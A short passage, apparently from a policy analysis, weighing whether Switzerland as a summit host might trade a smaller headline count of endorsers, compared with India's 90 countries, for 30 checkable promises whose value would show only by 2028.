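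The host would have to accept a less impressive headline. If Switzerland secured 30 checkable promises and 40 endorsers, observers in June 2027 would probably first compare the 40 endorsers with India's 90 countries. The value of the promises would become clear only in 2028, when another country would be the host.
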